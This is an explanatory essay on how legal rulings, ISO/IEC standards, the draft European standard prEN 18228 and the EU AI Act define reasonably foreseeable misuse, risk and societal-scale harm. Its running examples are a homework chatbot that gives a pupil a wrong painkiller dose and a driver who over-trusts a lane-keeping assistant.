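# How AI risk frameworks define misuse, reasonably foreseeable impact and societal-scale adverse events

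## What a definition of AI risk has to settle

An AI risk framework sets out which dangers of an AI system an organisation should look for and what it should do about them. Standards bodies, governments, university groups and AI companies write these frameworks. Some are law, like the European Union's AI Act, and others are voluntary, like the guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most define their scope with the same few terms: "misuse", "reasonably foreseeable", and "societal-scale" or "catastrophic". The meanings of these terms vary between frameworks, and the differences sometimes determine whether anyone has a duty to consider a given danger.

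Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot whose terms of use rule out medical advice. A fifteen-year-old with a fever asks it how many painkillers she can safely take, follows its wrong answer and ends up in hospital with liver damage. A definition of AI risk has to settle whether she misused the chatbot, since she used it for something its maker had excluded but meant no harm and broke no law. It also has to settle whether the company should have foreseen the injury. Perhaps nobody there had pictured this case, but a chatbot that answers whatever people type will get questions about health. The definition must also set the scale at which harm becomes societal. One injury is serious but not a disaster for society. Many people would judge differently if the same wrong answer reached two million pupils in one flu season, though it is hard to say how many pupils it should take.

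### Hazard, event, harm and purpose

A hazard is a source of danger. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. In the homework case, the hazard is a system that produces confident medical statements, some of them false. The event is somebody receiving such a statement and acting on it. Harm is the injury or damage that follows, in this case to a liver. Frameworks differ on whether damage to rights, the environment or society also counts as harm. Impact can mean any effect of a system, good or bad, but in risk assessment it usually means a possible bad effect that someone judges in advance. Likelihood is how probable an event or harm is, and severity is how bad it is.

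A product's intended purpose is the use its supplier says it is for, which the supplier may state in more than one place. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), a paper by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, includes the label, the instructions and promotional material among these places. A company that advertises "ask me anything" but forbids medical questions in its terms has published two intended purposes, and a user may have read only one of them.

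### Two meanings of risk

Safety standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A common shortcut is to multiply the two, which gives an expected loss. Very different risks can have the same expected loss. Suppose one AI product gives bad consumer advice that costs 10,000 people $100 each every year. Its expected loss is 10,000 × $100, or $1 million a year. Another product never causes small losses, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing down a financial network at a cost of $10 billion. Its expected loss is $10 billion ÷ 10,000, which is also $1 million a year.

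Hardly anyone would treat these as the same risk. Over ten years the first product costs about $10 million, a sum its maker can budget for. The second will most likely cost nothing, with about one chance in a thousand of a loss that could ruin the maker and many others. Kaplan and Garrick object to the multiplication for exactly this reason and prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence. In their definition a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

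R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can use that set to draw a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. The two products have the same average but very different curves. The chance of a year that costs more than $1 billion is zero for the first and 1 in 10,000 for the second. A discussion paper from SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, reports that many people consider simple multiplication unsuitable for very damaging events, even rare ones, and gives the nuclear sector as an example. A framework that singles out catastrophic events similarly gives the far end of the curve more attention than the average would justify.

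ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of an heir who does not yet know whether she will receive $1 million or $2 million. She is uncertain, they write, but nobody would say that she faces a risk. Under ISO 31000, she would face a risk if she had planned her affairs around $1.5 million, because she could receive more or less than she planned for.

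The ISO sense suits a board of directors, which has to weigh the chance that a product launch will beat its sales target as well as the chance that it will miss. It suits the case of the girl in hospital less well. Her injury counts through its effect on the company's objectives, so how much it counts depends largely on whether those objectives include the safety of strangers. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations addressed to NIST, notes in a footnote that risk can be positive or negative, but then considers only harmful events, as most writing on AI safety does.

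### Where "reasonably foreseeable" comes from

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" comes from negligence law, under which people pay for harm that their carelessness causes to others, and from product liability law, which deals with the makers and sellers of defective goods. Courts needed to limit what a defendant should answer for, so they limited it to harm that a careful person in the defendant's position should have expected.

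A definition based on foreseeability has to settle how likely the harm must have been. An often-cited answer comes from *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, decided in 1966 by the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia. The court held that a real risk is foreseeable even if it is remote, unless a reasonable person would brush it aside as far-fetched. In October 1951 the engineers of the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly let furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two ships, and two days later it caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something inflammable floating in it. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought such a fire possible only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that it was not reasonably foreseeable. The Privy Council disagreed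 because a competent chief engineer would have known that there was a real risk.

Low probability matters at a later step, when the court asks what a reasonable person would have done about the risk. The Privy Council used this to explain *Bolton v. Stone*, an earlier English case in which a cricket ball flew out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had reached that road about six times in 28 years, so the accident was plainly foreseeable. But the chance of hitting anyone was tiny, and a reasonable club could decide to do nothing about it. The ship's engineer had no such reason to ignore the risk, because he could have stopped the oil without expense or disadvantage. Justice Mason set out the same two steps in the High Court of Australia's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). An extremely unlikely risk may still be foreseeable, and the court then weighs its probability along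 with its magnitude and the difficulty of removing it.

American product liability cases often rely more heavily on foreseeability. In *Winnett v. Winnett* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Illinois, a four-year-old had put her fingers into the moving belt of a forage wagon on her grandfather's farm. The court limited a manufacturer's liability to intended or reasonably foreseeable uses, and to people whom a defect could foreseeably injure. It defined foreseeable as what "is objectively reasonable to expect, not merely what might conceivably occur". It held that a manufacturer need not expect anyone to let a small child approach a running wagon, and dismissed the claim against the manufacturer without a jury. This test is stricter than the one from Sydney Harbour, and it applies earlier, because a claim that fails it is dismissed before anyone considers how little a guard would have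 cost.

Justice Goldenhersh dissented, and his objection applies to every framework that uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". He asked whether somebody might get hurt by touching an unguarded mechanism, which is easy to foresee, while the majority had asked about a four-year-old and the holes in a moving screen. An event looks less foreseeable when it is described in more detail. For example, it is almost certain that a pupil will ask the homework chatbot about her health, but no developer could have listed the case of a feverish fifteen-year-old who takes a particular overdose on a particular evening.

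Both tests extend beyond the intended purpose. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), a head-on collision had driven the steering column of a Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that only intended use should count, and that cars are intended for transport, not collisions. The Eighth Circuit called this reading "much too narrow and unrealistic". It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A maker who knows this has to take collisions into account when designing a car.

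The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of US law, addresses foreseeable misuse in the products liability volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. According to *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in the product engineering trade magazine In Compliance, the comments to that volume say that a manufacturer can be liable for foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification as well as for ordinary use. The article also shows that the test gives little certainty in practice. Courts have held it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a candle to scent it, but unforeseeable that someone would hurl a beer bottle at a utility pole. They have disagreed about whether it is foreseeable that a youth would rock a drinks machine until it fell on him.

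### Three questions for every framework

The areas of law behind the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leave several points open, and AI frameworks settle them in different ways. Asking the same three questions about each framework shows how they differ.

A definition has to settle whose conduct can count as misuse and what intent it requires. In product safety, CEN and CENELEC count as misuse any use that departs from the manufacturer's information and from normal expectations, whether deliberately or by accident. They distinguish misuse in good faith, which a manufacturer may have to plan for, from abuse in bad faith or in knowing breach of the law, which it can generally ignore except in fields such as security. Much writing on AI uses "misuse" only for abuse of this kind, such as fraud, hacking or attempted poisoning. One document's definition may therefore cover the feverish girl but not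 the criminal, while another covers only the criminal. The person typing may also not be the only one who can misuse a system. If a school installs the homework chatbot in the nurse's office, the school is arguably the one misusing it.

A definition has to settle what the word "foreseeable" describes and who judges it. It can describe a use, a risk, an impact or an effect, and each choice gives an assessor a different list. The New Mexico Uniform Jury Instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse*, which judges read to juries in product cases, requires suppliers to consider foreseeable risks, but only those from uses they could reasonably foresee. The Restatement's rule on warnings, as quoted by the online law journal Jotwell, refers to "foreseeable risks of harm". An impact need not involve misuse. If pupils use a homework chatbot as its maker intended and learn less as a result, an assessor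 who looks only for foreseeable misuse will miss the harm, while one who looks for foreseeable impacts should find it.

Who judges foreseeability matters as much as what they judge. Juries decide after an accident, when almost anything looks predictable, while developers who follow a risk framework decide beforehand, using what they know at the time. They may know a lot. A company whose logs contain thousands of medical questions can hardly claim that it didn't foresee more of them. In Compliance notes that, in general, repeated misuse after a sale can make a previously unforeseeable misuse foreseeable. The same article warns that a manufacturer that includes a hazard in its risk assessment may give a plaintiff's lawyer an admission that the hazard was foreseeable, so it recommends some screening before hazards are listed. That advice is in tension with frameworks that ask for a broad search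 for possible misuses.

A definition of AI risk also has to settle how to treat dangers that nobody has thought of. Critics of a well-known US study of reactor safety complained that it covered only the accidents its analysts could imagine. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed an extra category, "other", with its own probability. A duty limited to what is foreseeable has no obvious place for such a category, which is a problem for AI models whose developers do not know in advance everything the models can do.

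*What makes an event large enough to be societal-scale?* A framework might define scale by the number of deaths, the money lost or the people affected, or instead by which institutions stop working or whether the damage is reversible. It also has to settle whether many small harms can add up to one large event. Barrett and colleagues think they can, where risks to individuals accumulate or are correlated. A chatbot is a good example of correlation, because every copy may give the same wrong answer on the same day. A definition that requires a single sudden disaster would exclude the two million pupils.

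### What a developer must assess, report and pay for

The answers determine what a developer has to do. The homework company has to test its product on medical questions if good-faith misuse counts, but can spend that time looking for cheats and hackers if only malicious use does. Where a law requires reports of serious or catastrophic incidents, its definition of severity determines whether the company has to report the overdose to a regulator.

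Whether a company must pay compensation also depends on definitions. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", giving the behaviour of children as an example. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Under that wording, the girl has a better claim than the terms of use suggest. The company could still contest it, because the preamble also says that information is not a product, and a chatbot's wrong answer could be classed as either.

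The consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A single overdose could therefore lead to a claim, but an AI failure that stopped a country's payments for a week might lead to very few, even though it would be societal-scale on almost any definition.

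## Misuse as predictable human behaviour in ISO standards

Engineers have to decide what misuse to expect while they can still change a design, and many rely on technical standards to do so. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, publish thousands of these standards. Compliance is voluntary, though laws and contracts often refer to them. The expert committees that write the standards get common safety terms from a guide for drafters, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. Standards for machinery and medical devices use its definition of misuse with small changes, and the draft European standard on AI risk contains a similar definition.

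### What Guide 51 counts as misuse

Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a product or system "in a way not intended by the supplier", provided that it "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, preserves the earlier wording from 1999, which is almost the same.

Intended use is use in line with the information supplied with a product or, if there is none, with "generally understood patterns of usage". By that definition, the girl's health question to the homework chatbot was an unintended use. If the company had published no information, her question might not have been misuse, because many people ask chatbots about their health. A supplier can therefore turn a use into a misuse by adding a line to the instructions, but it gains little by doing so, because Guide 51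 requires drafters to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

The words "readily predictable" describe what people do, not the accident that follows. This avoids some of the trouble in *Winnett* over how much detail to use in describing the accident. A designer who follows Guide 51 only has to predict that pupils will ask about their health. The problem of detail returns later, when the designer lists the hazardous events that could follow from such questions, but by then the designer has already listed the behaviour.

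A note to the definition extends it to the behaviour of all types of users, including the elderly, children and people with disabilities. Under the guide's procedure, the designer first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable consumers, and anyone else the product affects. Consumers can be vulnerable because of their age, literacy, or physical or mental condition, or because they cannot access the safety information. This procedure would at least have required the maker of the forage wagon in *Winnett* to consider who else was likely to be present on a farm.

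In the ISO/IEC standards, misuse need not be malicious or careless. ISO/IEC acknowledge that many suppliers feel their customers use products wrongly, but tell suppliers to design for known human behaviour anyway. They also warn in a note that few or no past incidents do not necessarily mean a low risk. The developer of a new AI product therefore cannot assume the product is low-risk just because it has no accident history.

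But the definition does not exclude malice either. Burglars predictably use crowbars to break in through windows, and a literal reader could call this reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*, the European paper that separates good-faith misuse from abuse, closes this gap by requiring the behaviour to be lawful as well as predictable. CEN and CENELEC offered the paper as possible input to a revision of Guide 51, not as a binding text.

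Guide 51 and the European paper also differ on the related phrase "reasonably foreseeable use". According to Guide 51, people who write about consumer safety increasingly use it to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The European paper leaves each standards committee to decide, within the relevant EU law, whether foreseeable use includes misuse. A developer who finds "foreseeable use" in a contract or regulation therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether it covers misuse.

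For each misuse on the list, Guide 51 puts safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users, such as warnings, last. It does not allow information to replace the other two. Forbidding medical questions in the terms of use would not be enough if the company could reasonably have made the chatbot decline them.

### Machinery and medical devices

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), or ISO 12100, repeats the definition but replaces "product or system" with "machine" and "supplier" with "designer". The change from supplier to designer matters little in most factories. The standard's examples of predictable behaviour at work are more useful than its definition. The Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100* (2012), lists losing control of a hand-held machine, acting on reflex when something goes wrong, losing concentration, taking the "line of least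 resistance", and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances. Designers must also take account of stress and fatigue when they estimate the risk.

Some of this behaviour is deliberate. A press operator might tape down the switch on a safety gate because the gate slows him down. ISO 12100 treats this as a design problem. It requires the designer to consider whether people can defeat a protective measure and what incentive they have to do so, for example when the measure slows production, is hard to use or looks pointless to the person it protects. Software users do something similar when they switch off a tiresome confirmation step.

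The 2010 definition has no test of legality. ISO is revising the standard, and the December 2024 draft, which appears with its 2025 successor in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), contains a note that puts illegal misuse and any behaviour that is not readily predictable outside the risk assessment. The same note includes an instruction for designers to consider cyberattacks that could affect safety. Most cyberattacks are illegal, so this is an exception to the exclusion of illegal misuse. It resembles the security exception in the European paper, probably for the same reason, which is that designers cannot protect an internet-connected machine if they ignore all crime.

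ISO 14971 is the governing standard on risk management for medical devices. Its definition, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, again matches Guide 51 except that the "manufacturer" replaces the supplier. ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry in the Serbian standards institute's online glossary, gives the same wording with two notes. One extends predictable behaviour to both lay and professional users. The other states that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, a point Guide 51 leaves open. The definition therefore covers a nurse who deliberately skips a step because the ward is busy.

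Device makers also use a category called "abnormal use", and the Johner Institute gives sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information as examples. It would also count a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms so that they don't go off at distracting moments. Like the press operator who taped his switch, the technician acts on purpose, for an understandable reason, and without meaning harm. Designers following the machinery standard would anticipate such behaviour, whereas the Johner Institute puts it in the same category as sabotage. The categories can overlap, since intentional disregard of a warning may also be readily predictable, and a careful manufacturer would probably do better to treat the technician's behaviour as foreseeable.

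### Driving automation and the exclusion of malice

Of the three fields, road vehicles have the most explicit definition of misuse. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a bug. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cars that are dangerous even though they work as specified, for example because the camera system does not recognise an unusual road sign. Its introduction singles out machine learning as an area where such shortfalls matter. The approach also fits much other AI, because a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine usually has no broken part.

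ISO 21448 defines misuse as usage that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. The notes to the definition exclude deliberate alterations to the system and use of the system "with the intention to cause harm", and they list overconfidence in the system's performance as a cause of misuse. The standard's scope also excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers, and feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

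The standard then divides misuse into direct and indirect, according to its place in the causal chain. Direct misuse can help trigger dangerous behaviour by the car itself, for example when a driver activates a motorway function in town, where it fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change the car's behaviour, but makes that behaviour harder to control or the crash more severe. The standard's examples are a driver who falls asleep at the wheel of a car that still needs supervision, and a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car drives itself.

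### A driver who trusts lane-keeping too much

Suppose a car has a hands-free motorway assistant at Level 2 on the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The manual makes this clear, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. The assistant makes no mistakes on the owner's commute for three months, and she begins to answer messages on the way. One morning she comes to roadworks where the old lane markings are still visible beside the new ones. The car follows the old markings towards a barrier, and she looks up too late to avoid it.

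Her inattention is indirect misuse. It left no one to correct the car's misreading of the road, but it did not cause the misreading. In a very similar example, ISO identifies three things that must coincide for harm to occur. The driver must be inattentive. A road condition, in this case the double markings, must trigger the weakness in the car's perception. Another condition, such as low sun in the lens, must trigger a weakness in the monitoring camera so that it misses the driver's inattention.

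Some invented numbers show why it matters that the definition includes her. Say that misleading markings occur on one trip in 10,000, that drivers are looking away at that moment 10% of the time, and that the camera misses 5% of those cases. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them on one trip is

1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

or one in two million. A fleet of a million cars that makes two million trips a day would have about one such event daily. Now let the system improve until drivers stop expecting mistakes, and let the share who look away rise from 10% to 40%. The fleet has four events a day, although no line of code has got worse. The manufacturer would need to cut the number of misleading markings that defeat the car to a quarter just to get back to where it was. The independence assumption may also be too kind, because the same low sun could dazzle the road camera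 and the driver camera together.

A manufacturer that ignored misuse would stop the calculation at the first factor and leave the rest to the driver, because she had agreed to supervise. ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to examine both why the car misread the road and why the camera missed her.

Small changes to the story change the classification. If she hangs a weight on the steering wheel of an older model to fool its sensor, she has probably altered the system or committed feature abuse, and the standard no longer applies to her. It certainly doesn't apply if she drives at a pedestrian on purpose. Her case is harder to classify if she knows the rule but puts on a film because she trusts the car more than the manual. Her trust is overconfidence, which the notes count as a cause of misuse, but her action is also deliberate and clearly against the intended use, which sounds like feature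 abuse. The text supports either reading. This case would be easier to classify under Guide 51, which depends only on whether drivers predictably do such things, and many people would expect them to.

The distinction between direct and indirect misuse also applies to the homework chatbot, though ISO wrote it for cars. The girl used the chatbot outside the conditions its maker had specified, much like the driver who activates a motorway function in town. A classmate who uses it for history homework, as intended, but copies the answers without checking them is closer to the driver who stops watching the road. A search for unintended topics would find only the girl's misuse.

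### Management standards and product safety standards

ISO and IEC have also written standards specifically for AI, four of which are relevant to risk and impact. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts the general risk guidance of ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to govern its use or development of AI. Auditors can certify organisations against this standard. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system.

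ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the ISO 31000 sense of risk, which centres on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a standard for organisations, but it requires them to assess an AI system's consequences for individuals, groups and societies, under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. On paper this is broader than Guide 51, which lists only harms to people's health, property and the environment. Such an assessment would cover the pupils who use a homework chatbot as intended and learn less.

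Management standards are weak on what must follow from the assessment. They require an organisation to have a process and follow it, but let it set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A product safety standard requires the risk from a particular product to be reduced to a tolerable level. The homework company could pass an audit of its management system in the same month that its chatbot put the girl in hospital, provided that it had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and reviewed it on schedule. Product standards also leave much to judgement, but they require that judgement to focus on the people who may get hurt.

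### The European draft standard on AI risk

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it needs a product safety type of standard. If a European standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafted prEN 18228. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, includes a long preview of the May 2026 text. The draft's introduction places it in the product safety tradition, and according to its scope, it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". An annex covers ISO 31000 separately.

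The sources of the draft's definitions show the same choice. The draft takes "continuous learning" from ISO/IEC 22989, but "hazard", "hazardous situation" and "risk" from Guide 51. "Severity" comes from a guide to safety in medical device standards, and the "risk management file", where a provider keeps its records, comes from ISO 14971, so most of the draft would be familiar to an engineer who has certified a medical device such as an infusion pump.

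JTC 21 takes its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse from Article 3(13) of the AI Act and adds its own notes. This definition differs from Guide 51's in two ways. First, it replaces "readily predictable" behaviour with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which makes it slightly circular because it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour. Second, it also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, so misuse need not come from human behaviour. If a travel company's AI agent starts sending customers' medical questions to the homework chatbot, the chatbot's provider may have to treat this as misuse it should have expected.

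One of the draft's notes repeats the point made for medical devices that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The definition does not exclude people who mean to cause harm, and other notes add that cyber threats can be hazards or cause them. A fraudster who uses an AI system to deceive pensioners could therefore belong on the provider's list, if such behaviour is foreseeable. ISO 21448 would exclude him because of his intention, and the European paper of 2021 would exclude him because he breaks the law, unless the committee were writing for a field like security. The draft contains less about malice than either document, so a provider that wants to exclude the fraudster will have to argue that it could not have foreseen his behaviour.

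JTC 21 changed the meaning of harm more than the meaning of misuse. It started from the definition in Guide 51, removed damage to property and the environment as harms in themselves, and added interference with fundamental rights. Such interference counts as harm even without loss or injury. The draft's example is someone reading another person's private information without consent. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights.

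The draft also treats vulnerability more broadly than Guide 51. It places everyone under 18 in a vulnerable group, so the fifteen-year-old qualifies regardless of her maturity. Adults can belong to one temporarily, for instance after losing a job or during a migration, or because their livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions. Guide 51 focuses mainly on whether a person can understand and avoid a hazard, while the draft also covers whether that person can contest a decision or claim compensation.

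The draft is late, which has affected both the procedure and the law. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards. It allows publication without the usual formal vote if the enquiry, in which national members and stakeholders comment on a draft, has a positive outcome. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that a month later the Commission proposed linking the start of the Act's high-risk rules to the availability of support such as harmonised standards.

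The enquiry on prEN 18228 opened on 7 May 2026. Finland's standards association, SFS, took comments until 9 July, according to its *prEN 18228* (2026). The German institute, DIN, published a bilingual edition in September with a deadline of 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is already out, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

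When CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote on a standard, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they skip it for prEN 18228, even a good objection to its definition of misuse will not change the first edition.

### Severity without a societal scale

All of these product standards treat severity as one of the two components of risk, but none sets a level at which an event becomes societal or catastrophic. ISO 12100 comes closest, with example grades for injury (slight, serious, death) and for the extent of harm (one person, several persons) (Standards Malaysia). These examples suit a workshop, but they would put a press that kills two operators and a failure that kills two thousand people in the same category, "death, several persons". The standard does require the designer to consider the highest foreseeable severity even when its probability is not high, so a rare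 disaster should at least appear in the assessment. However, it covers only harm to people, not damage to property or the environment.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 also refers to society, but as the source of the values used to judge risk rather than as a potential victim. It defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". This could still affect how large events are treated, because a society may tolerate many scattered accidents but not one disaster with the same total number of deaths. Guide 51 leaves it to drafters and suppliers to find out what those values are. Similarly, under ISO 21448 a manufacturer may set a numerical limit, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, but has to derive the number from traffic statistics or some other source.

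prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and does not specify the acceptable levels. A note to its definition of severity adds that no numerical measure is implied. It does recognise harm to groups of persons, and it lists disruption of critical infrastructure, so a provider has some hooks for a large event. They are limited ones. Suppose an AI failure stops a country's payments for a week. Under ISO 12100 this is no harm at all unless somebody gets hurt, and under Guide 51 it is doubtful, because lost business is not obviously damage to property. Under the European draft it counts if people go without medicine, or if the failure interferes with their rights, and the provider decides how severe it is. The two million pupils with the wrong dose are easier to include, since each injury is plainly harm to health, but no number of injuries moves the case into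 a category of its own.

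## Foreseeable misuse, systemic risk and serious incidents in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of the vocabulary of product safety into legal duties and adds a category for dangers to society as a whole. Three definitions in Article 3 set the scope of these duties. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" affects what providers of high-risk AI systems must plan for, "systemic risk" determines what developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess, and "serious incident" determines what providers must report. An event can meet one definition but not the others. For example, the girl's overdose is probably a serious incident but not a systemic risk.

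### Misuse by people and by other systems

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that could arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from its interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The Act adds the interaction with other systems to the wording of Guide 51.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Under the Act, the company's instructions, technical documentation, and sales materials and statements determine the software's intended purpose. If these mention only recruitment, a manager who uses the software to decide which current staff to dismiss is misusing it. The company should probably foresee this, because managers tend to find new uses for tools they already pay for. But if a salesman told the manager that the software suits "any staffing decision",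 the dismissals may fall within the intended purpose.

Interaction with other systems can produce misuse even when nobody decides to use the software differently. For example, the employer's payroll program might import the ranking scores and use them as a measure of productivity to set bonuses. It is harder to classify a case where an applicant's AI agent fills a CV with phrases that the software scores highly. The employer is still ranking applicants, as the company intended, so this may be a risk of intended use rather than misuse.

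### How Article 9 and Recital 65 create a duty

The duty to act on this definition comes from Article 9, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as sorting CVs, scoring credit and grading exams. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life. They must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use. They must also evaluate risks that may emerge under foreseeable misuse, take account of data they collect after the sale, and adopt measures to address the risks.

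Read literally, the step on adopting measures refers back only to the risks from intended use, which could suggest that a provider must study misuse but need not do anything about it. However, *Recital 65*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, states that a provider should implement mitigation measures for known and reasonably foreseeable risks in light of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they don't create duties themselves.

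The recital also restores Guide 51's phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which the definition replaces with "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". The difference may matter in borderline cases. The Privy Council found the fire in Sydney Harbour reasonably foreseeable, but few people would have called it readily predictable. A provider that wants a short list of misuses will prefer the recital's wording, but a regulator can answer that only the definition is binding.

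Recital 65 ties the prediction of misuse to the characteristics and use of the particular system, so a list of things people generally do with AI isn't enough. The provider should also describe in the instructions any known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, so that the organisation using the system can take them into account. Providers should not have to give the system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, but the recital encourages them to consider it.

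If the homework chatbot only answers pupils' questions, it probably isn't high-risk, so its maker has no duty under Article 9 to consider health questions. Adding a function that grades pupils' work for schools would probably make the product high-risk. The company would then have to consider risks to health as well, including those from a pupil who asks about painkillers, even though her question is equally predictable without the grading function.

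### Reading misuse through acceptable residual risk

Some legal scholars propose reading "reasonably foreseeable misuse" together with two other open terms in the Act, the "state of the art" and acceptable residual risk (the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions). They connect these terms to proportionality and to the safety engineering rule ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, an operator keeps reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. On this reading, a provider must anticipate what a reasonable risk manager would anticipate and match its precautions to the danger. It may then sell a system that still carries some risk, but the acceptable amount should fall as techniques improve.

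Some invented numbers show what the reading can do. Suppose 200,000 pupils use the school version of the chatbot, one in 50 asks it a health question in a given year, and one in 1,000 of those questions ends in an injury:

200,000 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 4 injuries a year

A filter that makes the chatbot decline health questions costs €30,000 a year and prevents three of the four injuries, which is €10,000 per injury prevented. A second AI model that checks every answer would prevent the fourth injury but cost €6 million a year. Under ALARP, the company must install the filter and can probably leave out the second model.

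The Act partly supports this result. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which would make no sense if providers had to eliminate every risk. However, it also requires them to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The second model is expensive but feasible, so a strict reading would require it. The scholars' reading has to treat a very high cost as a reason to stop reducing risk, although the quoted phrase does not mention cost.

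The reading is less useful for deciding which misuse is foreseeable. Four thousand pupils a year ask about their health, regardless of what it costs to protect them. If the company decided whether to list the behaviour based on the cost of a remedy, it might also leave out a warning that would cost almost nothing. The two steps from the *Wagon Mound* judgment avoid this by considering cost only in the second step.

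Article 9(3) lends the scholars' view some support because it brings in reasonableness early, limiting the whole process to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through development, design or adequate technical information. But a provider can nearly always supply information, so the limit should exclude few foreseeable misuses. Proportionality also doesn't establish how to weigh money against rights. It can help a company compare two filters, but not decide how many unfairly rejected job applicants are acceptable.

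### A general-purpose model has no single purpose

Article 3(13) treats misuse as a departure from an intended purpose, which is hard to apply to a product with no particular purpose. Article 3 describes a general-purpose model as capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider places it on the market. If a company describes its chatbot as an assistant for any task, hardly anything a user does with it is misuse. If the company lists 300 purposes, an assessor has to check each use against the list. If it forbids 40 uses in its terms, the company itself has decided what counts as misuse, perhaps to serve its own legal interests.

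The objection is weaker for a system that is already high-risk, because Article 9 covers intended use as well as misuse. If a use no longer counts as misuse, it counts as intended use, and the provider still has to assess its risks. However, the provider no longer has a manageable list of uses to assess. An assessor can work through the ways people might misuse software for ranking warehouse applicants, but not through everything people might ask an assistant that answers any question.

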